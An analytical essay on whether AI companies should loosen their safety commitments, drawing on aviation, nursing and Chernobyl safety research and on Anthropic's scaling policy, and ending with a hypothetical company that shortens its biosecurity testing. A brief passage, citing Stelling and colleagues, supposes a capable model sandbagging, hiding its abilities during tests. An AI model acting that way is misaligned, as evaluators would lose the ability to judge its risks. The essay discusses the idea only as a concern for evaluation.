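Even a large number of safe trials can be less reassuring than it sounds. In a study described by Georgetown University, surveillance equipment at four American airports recorded 483,283 interactions between taxiing aircraft in one month, and no collisions. The rule of three puts the upper bound at about one collision in 161,000 interactions. At that rate, the four airports would still have about three collisions a month. After any run of safe trials, the bound allows for roughly three accidents in another run of the same length.

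The calculation also makes the company's record look more reassuring than it is, because it treats successive models as similar trials when each is usually more capable than the last. If the risk rose by a tenth with every release, twenty safe releases would be consistent with a risk as high as roughly 30% for the twenty-first. If the risk doubled every time, the company could infer almost nothing about the next release from the previous twenty. The risk may instead be falling because safeguards are improving, and the company cannot determine which is happening from a count of past releases.

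If the safeguard was in place for all twenty releases, a company that wants to drop it on these grounds also has no experience of releasing without it. The nurse who has been scanning spare barcodes for a year at least has experience of the short cut.

Operators do not always have better evidence, though. Koppel and colleagues' logs contain tens of thousands of scanner overrides, but no one recorded which of them did harm. People learn about a risk from repetition only if they can see the harm and connect it to what they did.

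### Why a wide bound is not an alarm

None of this shows that AI releases are dangerous. The 13.9% is the highest risk that fits comfortably with twenty safe releases, and it is a poor guess at the actual risk. Much lower risks fit the same record even better:

| True risk per trial | Chance of 20 safe trials | Chance of 10,000 safe trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | less than 0.01% |
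| 1% | 82% | practically zero |
| 10% | 12% | practically zero |

Someone who thinks the risk per release is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% learns very little from twenty safe releases. The probability they assign to the 1% risk should fall only from 50% to 45%. After 10,000 safe trials, they could practically rule it out.

With so few trials, beliefs about the risk must rest mostly on other information, such as tests of the model's abilities, attempts to break its safeguards, and arguments about who might misuse it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all such information when an event has never happened. It concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative", warning that people who use the 95% bound to be cautious may get bad results in later decisions based on it.

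*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several of these bounds compounds their pessimism. A critic who multiplied worst cases could make almost any technology look unacceptably risky. The fact that nothing has gone wrong so far is weak support for loosening a commitment and no evidence that a catastrophe is due.

### Lucky escapes

People tend to be more reassured by a clean record than the statistics justify, even when they know that luck was involved. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this with students and with NASA employees and contractors in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped prevent a failure.

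In the first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to one of three outcomes: the mission succeeded, narrowly escaped failure, or failed. Ratings were similar after a success and a narrow escape, but significantly different after a failure. If a company's board judges executives the same way, an executive who cuts a safety test and avoids harm only by luck will seem to have made a sound decision.

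In the second set of studies, participants who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than participants who did not. Dillon and Tinsley found that this was not fully explained by participants learning from the near misses, each of which is slight evidence that the danger is small. Participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. An executive could therefore repeat the official risk figure accurately and still act as though it had fallen.

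Later experiments produced the same pattern with other hazards. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) examined decisions about flood insurance and evacuation. People who had escaped flood damage by luck chose less insurance, and some chose none. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, this was true of specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters as well as the general public, so expertise does little to prevent the effect.

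Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect. One of the study's settings was deep-water oil drilling, which is closer to a company's decisions than hurricane insurance is.

The improvement may be modest. Sandman (2014), in *Interpreting Near Misses*, reads this research as showing that an alarming account of a near miss only restores the caution people would have had without hearing about it.

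Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, also offers the best defence of people who find near misses reassuring. When people don't know how often a type of near miss turns into an accident, each one is evidence that it seldom does, so it is rational to worry less. More near misses mean more danger only if people already know that rate.

The airport data illustrate his point. Aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 40 times that month. If one in ten of these near misses led to a collision, the chance of getting through all 40 safely would be only about 1.5%, so anyone who believed that ratio should revise it downwards. But the upper bound on the ratio is still about 7%, so it would be rash to stop worrying.

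Sandman adds that near misses, like violations, are easy to find after an accident and prove little unless someone also counts the ones that were not followed by an accident.

So the experiments only partly support the warning reading. They show how accepting one risk could lead a group to accept the next, and they suggest a psychological mechanism for what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, but they do not show that this is happening at any particular company. Most participants also made hypothetical choices alone, whereas a company's executives have colleagues, lawyers and safety staff who may object.

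Real organisations can learn from some near misses. Using data from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that American airlines learned from a near miss when it belonged to a recognised category and people already knew that this category had caused accidents. According to Georgetown University's account, Madsen thinks airlines may have failed to learn from other near misses. AI companies will have trouble meeting the second condition, because the catastrophes that their frameworks mainly address have not yet happened.

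### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Aviation became safe partly by investigating crashes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that this approach cannot work for a disaster that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, because no one would be in a position to apply the lesson. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes a similar argument about AI that also covers harms short of extinction. It goes roughly like this:

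1. Older industries improved their safety practices bit by bit, by learning from accidents.
2. Some harms from AI could be irreversible or global.
3. After such a harm there may be little or no chance to correct the practice that led to it.
4. AI capabilities may also improve before anyone has built adequate safeguards.
5. So developers need to act on risks before the accidents happen.

Stelling and her colleagues add that a capable model might hide its abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A company could then run a careful trial and draw the wrong conclusion from a good result.

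The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued the opposite case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He thought people learn most of what they know about safety by trying things, and that a society that permits no trial without a guarantee against error will give up safety as well as progress. Applied to safety frameworks, the argument is that companies wrote their first commitments with very little evidence, before the relevant models existed. Some of those commitments were bound to be wrong, and a company that may never change them would have to keep following the wrong ones.

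Stelling and colleagues accept much of this. They think the frameworks' low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that leaving room for discretion may be pragmatic when so much is technically uncertain.

Wildavsky's argument is strongest where people can see and survive their errors. It fits the testing interval and the review schedule very well, but it fits the security of model weights much less well, because a company cannot get stolen weights back. On its own, though, the argument about irreversible harm would rule out every loosening, and every model release too, because even a minute chance of causing a bad enough disaster seems to outweigh any benefit. To be useful, it needs some estimate of how likely the disaster is and how much the safeguard reduces that likelihood.

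Keeping a commitment may also have effects that are hard to undo. A company that lost its lead by pausing alone, as Anthropic feared it would, might never regain it. That claim is uncertain, but like the argument for keeping commitments, it concerns a loss that may be permanent, so the permanence of catastrophes is not enough reason to dismiss it.

Even if the early rules were guesses, it also doesn't follow that they should be looser, because guesses can be too lax as well as too strict. If companies were only correcting random errors, we would expect them to tighten commitments about as often as they loosened them, but most of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced were weakenings, removals or moves to other documents. An innocent explanation is that a prudent company starts with a wide safety margin and narrows it as it learns more, but a company that gives this explanation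 should be able to say what it has learned.

### Who has to prove what

If the main worry is irreversible harm, the company has to show that the risk will stay low after the loosening, and any serious doubt is a reason to keep the commitment. If the main worry is that the company knew little when it made the commitment, this standard seems unfair, because nobody proved that the original commitment was right. On that view, the new rule only needs better evidence than the old one had.

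A rough calculation helps to show when each standard is reasonable. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit per release, and dropping it would add some probability *q* of a harm that costs *H* units. Dropping it is worthwhile only if *q* × *H* is less than 1. All the numbers here are invented:

- For a minor procedural clause, *H* might be 10. The company needs to show that *q* is below 10%, and about 30 uneventful trials without the safeguard would do it.
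- For a safeguard against a serious accident, *H* might be 1,000. Now *q* must be below 0.1%, which would take about 3,000 trials.
- For a safeguard against a catastrophe, *H* might be 1,000,000. It would take about 3 million trials, and no AI company will ever release that many models.

A company can reasonably try a looser version of the first kind of clause and see what happens. Experience can never be enough to justify loosening the third kind, so the company needs other evidence.

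The value of waiting also differs. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible decision is worth delaying somewhat more when better information is coming. A company that keeps a needless safeguard for another year loses that year's expense and can then drop it, but it may not get the chance to restore a necessary safeguard once it has dropped it.

The strength of this reason depends on how useful the coming information will be. Anthropic's inconclusive biology trial suggests that waiting will not always settle the question. But a company can also use the time to strengthen its safeguards, which would help even if the question stayed open.

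The text of a commitment is always easy to change back, so the burden of proof for loosening it depends on whether anyone could undo what the company will do under the new text. A company can usually withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, although it cannot undo harm that users have already done with it. Once it has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. A loosening that permits publishing weights therefore needs much better evidence than one that only permits running a model on the company's own computers.

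According to Stelling and colleagues, such evidence usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The argument can rest on any of three claims: that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, that the company's controls would prevent harm even if it could, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

The first claim is the easiest to test, but companies can no longer make it once their models become capable enough. Anthropic's quick tests in biology no longer support it. A company in that position has to rely on its controls or on the model's good behaviour, so it is poorly placed to loosen the controls without strong evidence that the model behaves well.

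## Which lessons survive the transfer

Much of the practical advice that safety scientists give managers suits an AI company as well as it suits a railway. Their advice about blame doesn't suit an AI company, although executives would probably welcome it most.

### Blame and just culture

Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, describes a just culture as one in which people trust that they can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, and know which behaviour managers will not accept. He rejects a no-blame culture because workers would not take seriously an amnesty that covered sabotage or drunkenness. Judging from experience, he thinks perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts deserve no blame.

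That estimate has little bearing on executives, because it covers slips and honest mistakes as well as violations, and loosening a safety framework is a deliberate act.

To find the few acts that do deserve blame, Reason gives managers a series of questions about any act that contributed to an accident or a narrow escape. Slightly simplified, they run:

1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it was something like sabotage, and probably a matter for the courts.
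2. Was the person under the influence of alcohol or unauthorised drugs? If so, the person is usually to blame.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If so, was the procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct? If it was, the violation may have been reckless. If it was not, the fault lies more with the system.
4. Would a similar person in the same situation have done the same? If so, the act was probably blameless.

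The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason takes from Neil Johnston. A manager imagines replacing the worker with someone of the same trade and comparable experience, who sees events as they looked at the time. If the replacement would probably have done the same, blaming the worker only hides the system's faults. Reason also suggests asking the worker's peers whether they could be sure they would have acted differently.

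### "Any rival would have done the same"

An executive who has loosened a commitment might borrow the substitution test as a defence:

1. Put another competent executive in charge of the same company, with the same rivals and investors.
2. That executive would probably have loosened the commitment too.
3. If a replacement would have done the same, the fault lies in the situation.
4. So nobody should blame the executive.

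The second step is plausible. Four leading developers weakened the same kind of promise to pause, although OpenAI and Anthropic have both since slowed some of their work. But there are very few possible replacements, and someone who would refuse to race is unlikely to be running one of these companies. An AI executive's peers are mostly competitors who have made similar choices and would like to see them excused, whereas a nurse's peers include thousands of people with nothing at stake in her case.

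The third step is weaker because it assumes that the person did not create the situation. A drunk signalman could truthfully say that any equally drunk signalman would have missed the light. James Reason does not accept this as an excuse, because the signalman chose to drink, so managers ask about alcohol before they apply the substitution test.

Executives choose some parts of their situation and not others:

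| Part of the situation | How far executives created it |
|---|---|
| The wording of the commitment | Entirely, if they were in charge when the company wrote it |
| The launch date | Almost entirely |
| Investors' expectations | Largely, since the company sought their money |
| The pace of rivals | Partly, since each release puts pressure on the others |
| The lack of binding rules | A little, since companies lobby but legislators decide |
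| Poor tests for dangerous abilities | Hardly at all, since the science is young |

The test therefore protects an executive who loosened a commitment because nobody knew how to measure the threshold, but gives almost no protection to an executive who loosened one to meet a launch date. A new chief executive who inherits both the commitment and the launch date has a better claim to leniency than the predecessor who set them, at least for the first few months.

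Good motives can still count in an executive's favour. In 1975, the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi misheard an instruction and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below the airfield. The captain saw the ground just in time. The co-pilot was drowsy from unauthorised medicine he had taken for a tapeworm, which Reason considers less blameworthy than taking drugs for fun. Anthropic's leaders say they entered the AI race to make it safer. If so, their motive reduces their blame in the same way, but they still chose to enter.

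Two of Amodei's own views also make the defence harder for him to use. In his November essay, he argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He also believes that Anthropic's good practices spread to its rivals. If they do, its loosening of safety commitments may spread too, and Anthropic would then be partly responsible for the conditions in which its rivals loosen their own.

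The test also concerns events as they unfold, whereas Anthropic was acting on a forecast. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) describes a world in which careful developers pause while careless ones set the pace, and says that "this situation has not yet arisen". Preparing for it may have been wise, but a shunter who stepped between the wagons was responding to a short coupling that was already in front of him.

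The legal idea of recklessness suits executives better. Reason explains that a surgeon and the promoter of a circus tightrope act both foresee that someone may die, but are reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable. That depends on how likely the harm is and how valuable the activity is to society. What other surgeons would have done does not settle it. Anthropic requires its own Risk Reports to answer a similar question, whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide the answer themselves, whereas someone else decides whether a surgeon was reckless.

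The lesson about blame holds in part. It still makes sense to examine the situation before judging the person, but the presumption that the person is probably blameless fails for people who created much of the situation themselves.

### Chernobyl and the people above the operators

When safety scientists excuse an operator, they usually then examine the people higher up. Two international reports on Chernobyl show how much this can change the explanation of an accident.

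In August 1986, Soviet experts presented their account of the Chernobyl disaster to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. They and the agency's advisory group, INSAG, then prepared the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. According to NEI Magazine, INSAG-1 adopted the Soviet position that only flagrant violations of the safety rules could have turned the reactor's design weaknesses into a disaster.

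The advisory group revised this view six years later in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7:

| What the operators did | View in 1986 | View in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | The rules forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | The shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
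| Disabled the emergency cooling system | A violation | The Chief Engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |
| Let the reserve of control rods in the core fall too low | A violation | A violation, but the operators did not know how much it mattered and could not easily check the figure |

Some of the famous violations at Chernobyl were therefore not violations. Hudson and colleagues found five, but any such count depends on which report one uses.

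The later report puts much more weight on the design. The rods that should have shut the reactor down had graphite sections below the part that absorbed neutrons. As a fully raised rod came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. Engineers had discovered this at another plant in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and said he would correct the design, but he did not. Apparently many people believed the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never occur.

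The chief designer resembles an AI executive more than anyone in the control room does. He knew about a hazard and promised a safeguard but did not deliver it, while other people worked next to the reactor. Anyone who uses safety science to defend an executive should expect it to trace an accident's causes to people in the designer's position.

A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA reprinted, came close to applying the substitution test to the Chernobyl operators. It cited psychologists who had found the plant's staff "no better, but no worse" than staff at other nuclear plants. This is good evidence that the operators were not unusually reckless, but weaker evidence that another shift would have made the same choices that night, because the psychologists compared personalities and qualifications, not decisions.

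INSAG-7 also faults the operators. When they could not reach the planned power of about 700 megawatts, they went ahead at 200, changing the test on the spot without approval. INSAG-7 calls this the most reprehensible thing they did.

The history of the two reports is also a reason to be wary of first accounts. In 1986 INSAG found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not try to construct another, even though it came from a government with an obvious interest in blaming the night shift.

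Executives can reply that they are not at the top of the hierarchy either. They answer to investors, compete in markets they do not control, and work under laws others write. INSAG-7 partly supports them, because it traces poor safety at Chernobyl to a national regulator too weak to resist pressure for production. Legislators who leave AI companies to regulate themselves deserve some of the criticism when the companies do it badly.

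But people lower down are still at fault even when those above them share the blame. INSAG-7 faults the designers, the regulators and the operators. AI executives also have more influence over the laws they work under than a reactor operator had. Nobody in the control room could have improved Soviet regulation, whereas Amodei can publish an outline for federal legislation and expect people in Washington to read it.

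### Asking why the rule is hard to follow

One lesson that survives is that a company that finds a commitment hard to keep should work out whether the problem is the commitment itself or the work around it, as hospitals had to do when nurses could not get a cart through a door.

Anthropic did this in public in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under its policy. Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short:

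- It finished a round of tests three days late, and doubled the interval between rounds.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with better ones, although its policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. It clarified the text.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. It began tracking these gaps.
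- Tests in one area were not designed to show that models were still a set distance from danger, a sixfold margin of scale. It replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

The third case is the best example to follow, because Anthropic kept the requirement and worked to improve its own practice. In the first and fourth, it relaxed the rule. Both changes may have been right, since rushing tests makes them worse and nobody could calculate the margin confidently. But one of the two general lessons Anthropic drew was that its policies needed more flexibility. Any company reviewing its own shortfalls has reason to favor that conclusion, so an outsider should sit in on the review.

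### Involving the people affected

Hale and Borys want the people who follow a rule to help write it. Applied literally to an AI company, this would give executives a power they already have, so the lesson has to change.

A shunter follows the rule about standing between wagons, and his life depends on it, so consulting him brings in both practical knowledge of the rule and the interests of the person it protects. In an AI company, the people with practical knowledge are mostly the evaluators and security staff, and the people at risk are mostly members of the public, so both groups need a say.

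Staff are easier to include. Reason describes aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres with very few serious failures, where staff look for flaws in the standard procedures and propose changes, which someone then checks. Anthropic asks employees to comment on its Risk Reports, and version 3.4 of its policy requires it to show an unredacted copy to at least 200 employees.

A practical way to involve the public would be to publish a draft of each revision and invite comments before adopting it. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. After version 3.0 came out, outside readers noticed that the threshold for automated research was ambiguous, and Anthropic corrected it 37 days later. If it had published a draft, it could have made the correction before the policy took effect.

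A comment period would mostly attract specialists, rivals and campaigners. They don't represent people in general, but they would probably notice a missing safeguard.

### Exceptions that expire

A safe workplace needs an open way to depart from a rule that does not fit, because otherwise people will depart from it quietly. For nuclear plants, INSAG-7 recommends stopping a test if its procedure turns out to be defective and following a planned process to evaluate any change. This lesson is especially relevant to executives, because someone with the power to rewrite a rule may change it permanently when they need only a single exception.

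Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to stop requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders shows the difference, because Anthropic and Karnofsky give reasons for it that call for different remedies. Anthropic argues in its changelog that the protection was unnecessary. It says the main biological danger came from many people getting unguarded access, which was more likely through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. If that is right, a permanent amendment made sense. Karnofsky thought there was too little time to put the protection in place, and if that was the real obstacle, a waiver for one model, with an end date, would have been enough.

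A useful waiver would name the clause, the model, the reason, the substitute protection and the date it ends. The end date matters most. NASA also had an open process for granting exceptions, and used it to waive the launch constraint on the shuttle's O-rings flight after flight.

### Independent approval

This lesson also applies to executives, who need it more than operators do. Executives may be able to grant themselves an exception, while an operator usually has to persuade someone else.

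The IAEA concluded that better safety analysis, combined with independent and formal approval of changes to design and procedures, would have done much to prevent Chernobyl. Approval from inside the plant was not enough, since the Chief Engineer approved disabling the emergency cooling and the reactor then ran at half power without it for hours. Running without it did not cause the accident, but INSAG saw it as a sign of how lightly plant staff treated their protective systems.

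Besides the board's approval of policy changes, Anthropic has several parts of an independent system:

- The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway. This amounts to a special procedure for the excuse that any rival would have done the same.
- The trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family or romantic relationship with anyone there.
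- About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures.

None of these gives an outsider the power to refuse a loosening. The trust is only consulted about revisions, the reviewers comment on reports, and the annual check covers procedures, not results. One person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and receives complaints that someone has broken it.

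Independence also has drawbacks. An approver who knows much less than the staff may approve everything or refuse everything. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, might help, and he says Anthropic has begun working with some. They would make good approvers if they had a veto.

GovAI accepts that few suitable organisations exist and suggests that a company could help create them by committing to use them. Until then, GovAI says, Anthropic will be "grading its own homework".

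### Keeping the original standard in view

On a railway, the old standard stays in the rule book even when people ignore it. The lesson also holds for a company that revises its framework, but it takes more effort to apply because the revision replaces the old standard, and the company has to preserve it deliberately.

The effort is worthwhile, as NASA's experience shows. Its engineers came to judge O-ring damage by what earlier flights had survived, although the original design allowed no damage.

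Anthropic keeps some of its old standards as recommendations for the industry. Its Risk Reports must discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the thresholds in those recommendations and, where relevant, whether it meets the corresponding standards. It also keeps an archive of smaller goals that it has completed or significantly changed, with each goal's original wording and target date.

The recommendations are less firm as a baseline because Anthropic can also revise them, and it says it expects them to change a great deal. It has already rewritten the threshold for automated research twice since February 2026. A firmer baseline would be the original text of the first commitment on each subject, with a yearly statement of how far current practice falls short of it or exceeds it.

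Some old standards should be abandoned. A company could keep the original text unchanged and explain beside it why the company no longer believes in that standard, so that readers could judge the explanation.

### Recording and counting deviations

This lesson changes because a company can loosen a commitment without breaking any rule. Anyone counting broken rules also has to count weakened ones, as Zhu did.

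Anthropic reports some departures from its safeguards and some changes to its policy. Under version 3.4 of the policy, its Risk Reports must describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report, including temporary ones, and any failure to meet its public goals. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes since the last report, which covers two revised thresholds and changes to dates, redactions and outside review. Readers can also count the changes themselves in the redlines that Anthropic publishes for most revisions.

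A rise in reported deviations does not necessarily mean that safety has worsened. NASA's confidential reporting scheme for American aviation received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s, but flying had not become five times as dangerous. At British Airways, the number of safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number describing serious risks fell by two thirds in the last two of those years. Similarly, an AI company that goes from no reported deviations to a dozen may have only started looking for them.

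Some of the monitoring can be automatic. British Airways scanned the flight recorder data from every flight for unsafe events, so it did not rely on pilots to report themselves. If an event was serious, a union representative spoke to the crew and kept their names from management. Anthropic plans something similar in its policy, which describes keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI tools to search them for problems. To copy the airline fully, it would also need someone outside management to read the results. Executives who approve loosening a safety commitment should be named, however, because the public has good reason to know who they are.

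### Protecting people who report

For ordinary staff, this lesson holds almost unchanged. Reason lists five features of successful reporting schemes, and Anthropic's arrangements can be compared with each:

| What Reason recommends | What Anthropic has |
|---|---|
| Protection from punishment, as far as practicable | A promise to protect staff from retaliation |
| Confidentiality | Anonymous reports |
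| Separation between those who receive reports and those who can punish | A choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Quick and useful feedback | Quarterly updates to the board; the policy does not mention updates to staff |
| Ease of reporting | Since early 2026, a way to ask informally whether something breaks the policy |

The separation of reporting from management is the weakest part, because most of the people who receive reports are still the reporter's bosses. A scheme run by an outside body, like the one NASA runs for the airlines, would be better.

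Under both Anthropic's scheme and OpenAI's, an employee can report that the company has broken its policy, but an employee who thinks a revision to that policy is dangerous has no violation to report. Anthropic partly fills this gap by promising not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

American pilots who promptly report their own violations to NASA's scheme can escape a fine or suspension, but only if the violation was inadvertent. Executives who loosen a commitment do so deliberately, so they should not get the same protection for that decision, though they deserve some credit for being candid about it.

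The benefits of reporting schemes are also easy to overstate. Reason cites a Swedish study, mainly of accidents to individual workers, in which a new scheme produced more suggestions but no significant fall in accidents. After the researchers trained people to recognise important incidents, injuries became 56% less severe, but accidents were just as frequent.

### A hypothetical loosening

Suppose an invented company, Merrow, has promised that an outside team will spend eight weeks testing whether each new model gives dangerous help with biological weapons before its general release. In earlier rounds the team found eleven serious weaknesses: eight in the first two weeks, one in the next two, and two after that.

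Merrow's next model is ready three weeks before its launch date. The company changes "eight weeks" to "an appropriate period", has the team test for two weeks, and launches on time. It says that a fixed period no longer suits the pace of development and that any rival would have done the same.

| Lesson | Merrow's conduct | A better course |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the situation before the person | It blames its rivals for a date that it chose | Admit that the launch date is the problem |
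| Ask why the rule is hard to follow | It says only that the pace has changed | Find out whether testing could start on an unfinished model |
| Involve those affected | It consults nobody outside management | Ask the testers, and publish a draft |
| Use exceptions that expire | It changes the rule for every future model | Waive four of the eight weeks before launch, for this model only, and sell only to vetted customers until the team finishes |
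| Get independent approval | Its chief executive approves the change | Ask someone with no stake in the launch, who can say no |
| Keep the original standard | The number eight disappears | State in the model's report that four of eight weeks were complete at launch |
| Record deviations | It records none, since it broke no rule | Log the waiver, and review the rule if a second one follows within a year |
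| Protect people who report | A worried tester can complain only to the launch manager | Let testers go directly to the board |

Merrow has a case for a shorter test, since most of the weaknesses turned up early. But a two-week test would have missed three of the eleven, and the weaknesses that take longest to find are not necessarily the least dangerous. Under the waiver, the team would still have two to find after the first sales, when only vetted customers had the model.

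If a rival had already released an equally capable model with no safeguards, Merrow's delay would protect fewer people. That claim belongs in the waiver request, where the approver can check whether it is true.

Merrow might eventually be right to shorten the test permanently. If the last four weeks of the test turned up nothing in the next five rounds, that would be some evidence for shortening it, but not much. By the same formula that applies to safe releases, five empty rounds are still compatible with a late discovery in almost half of rounds.
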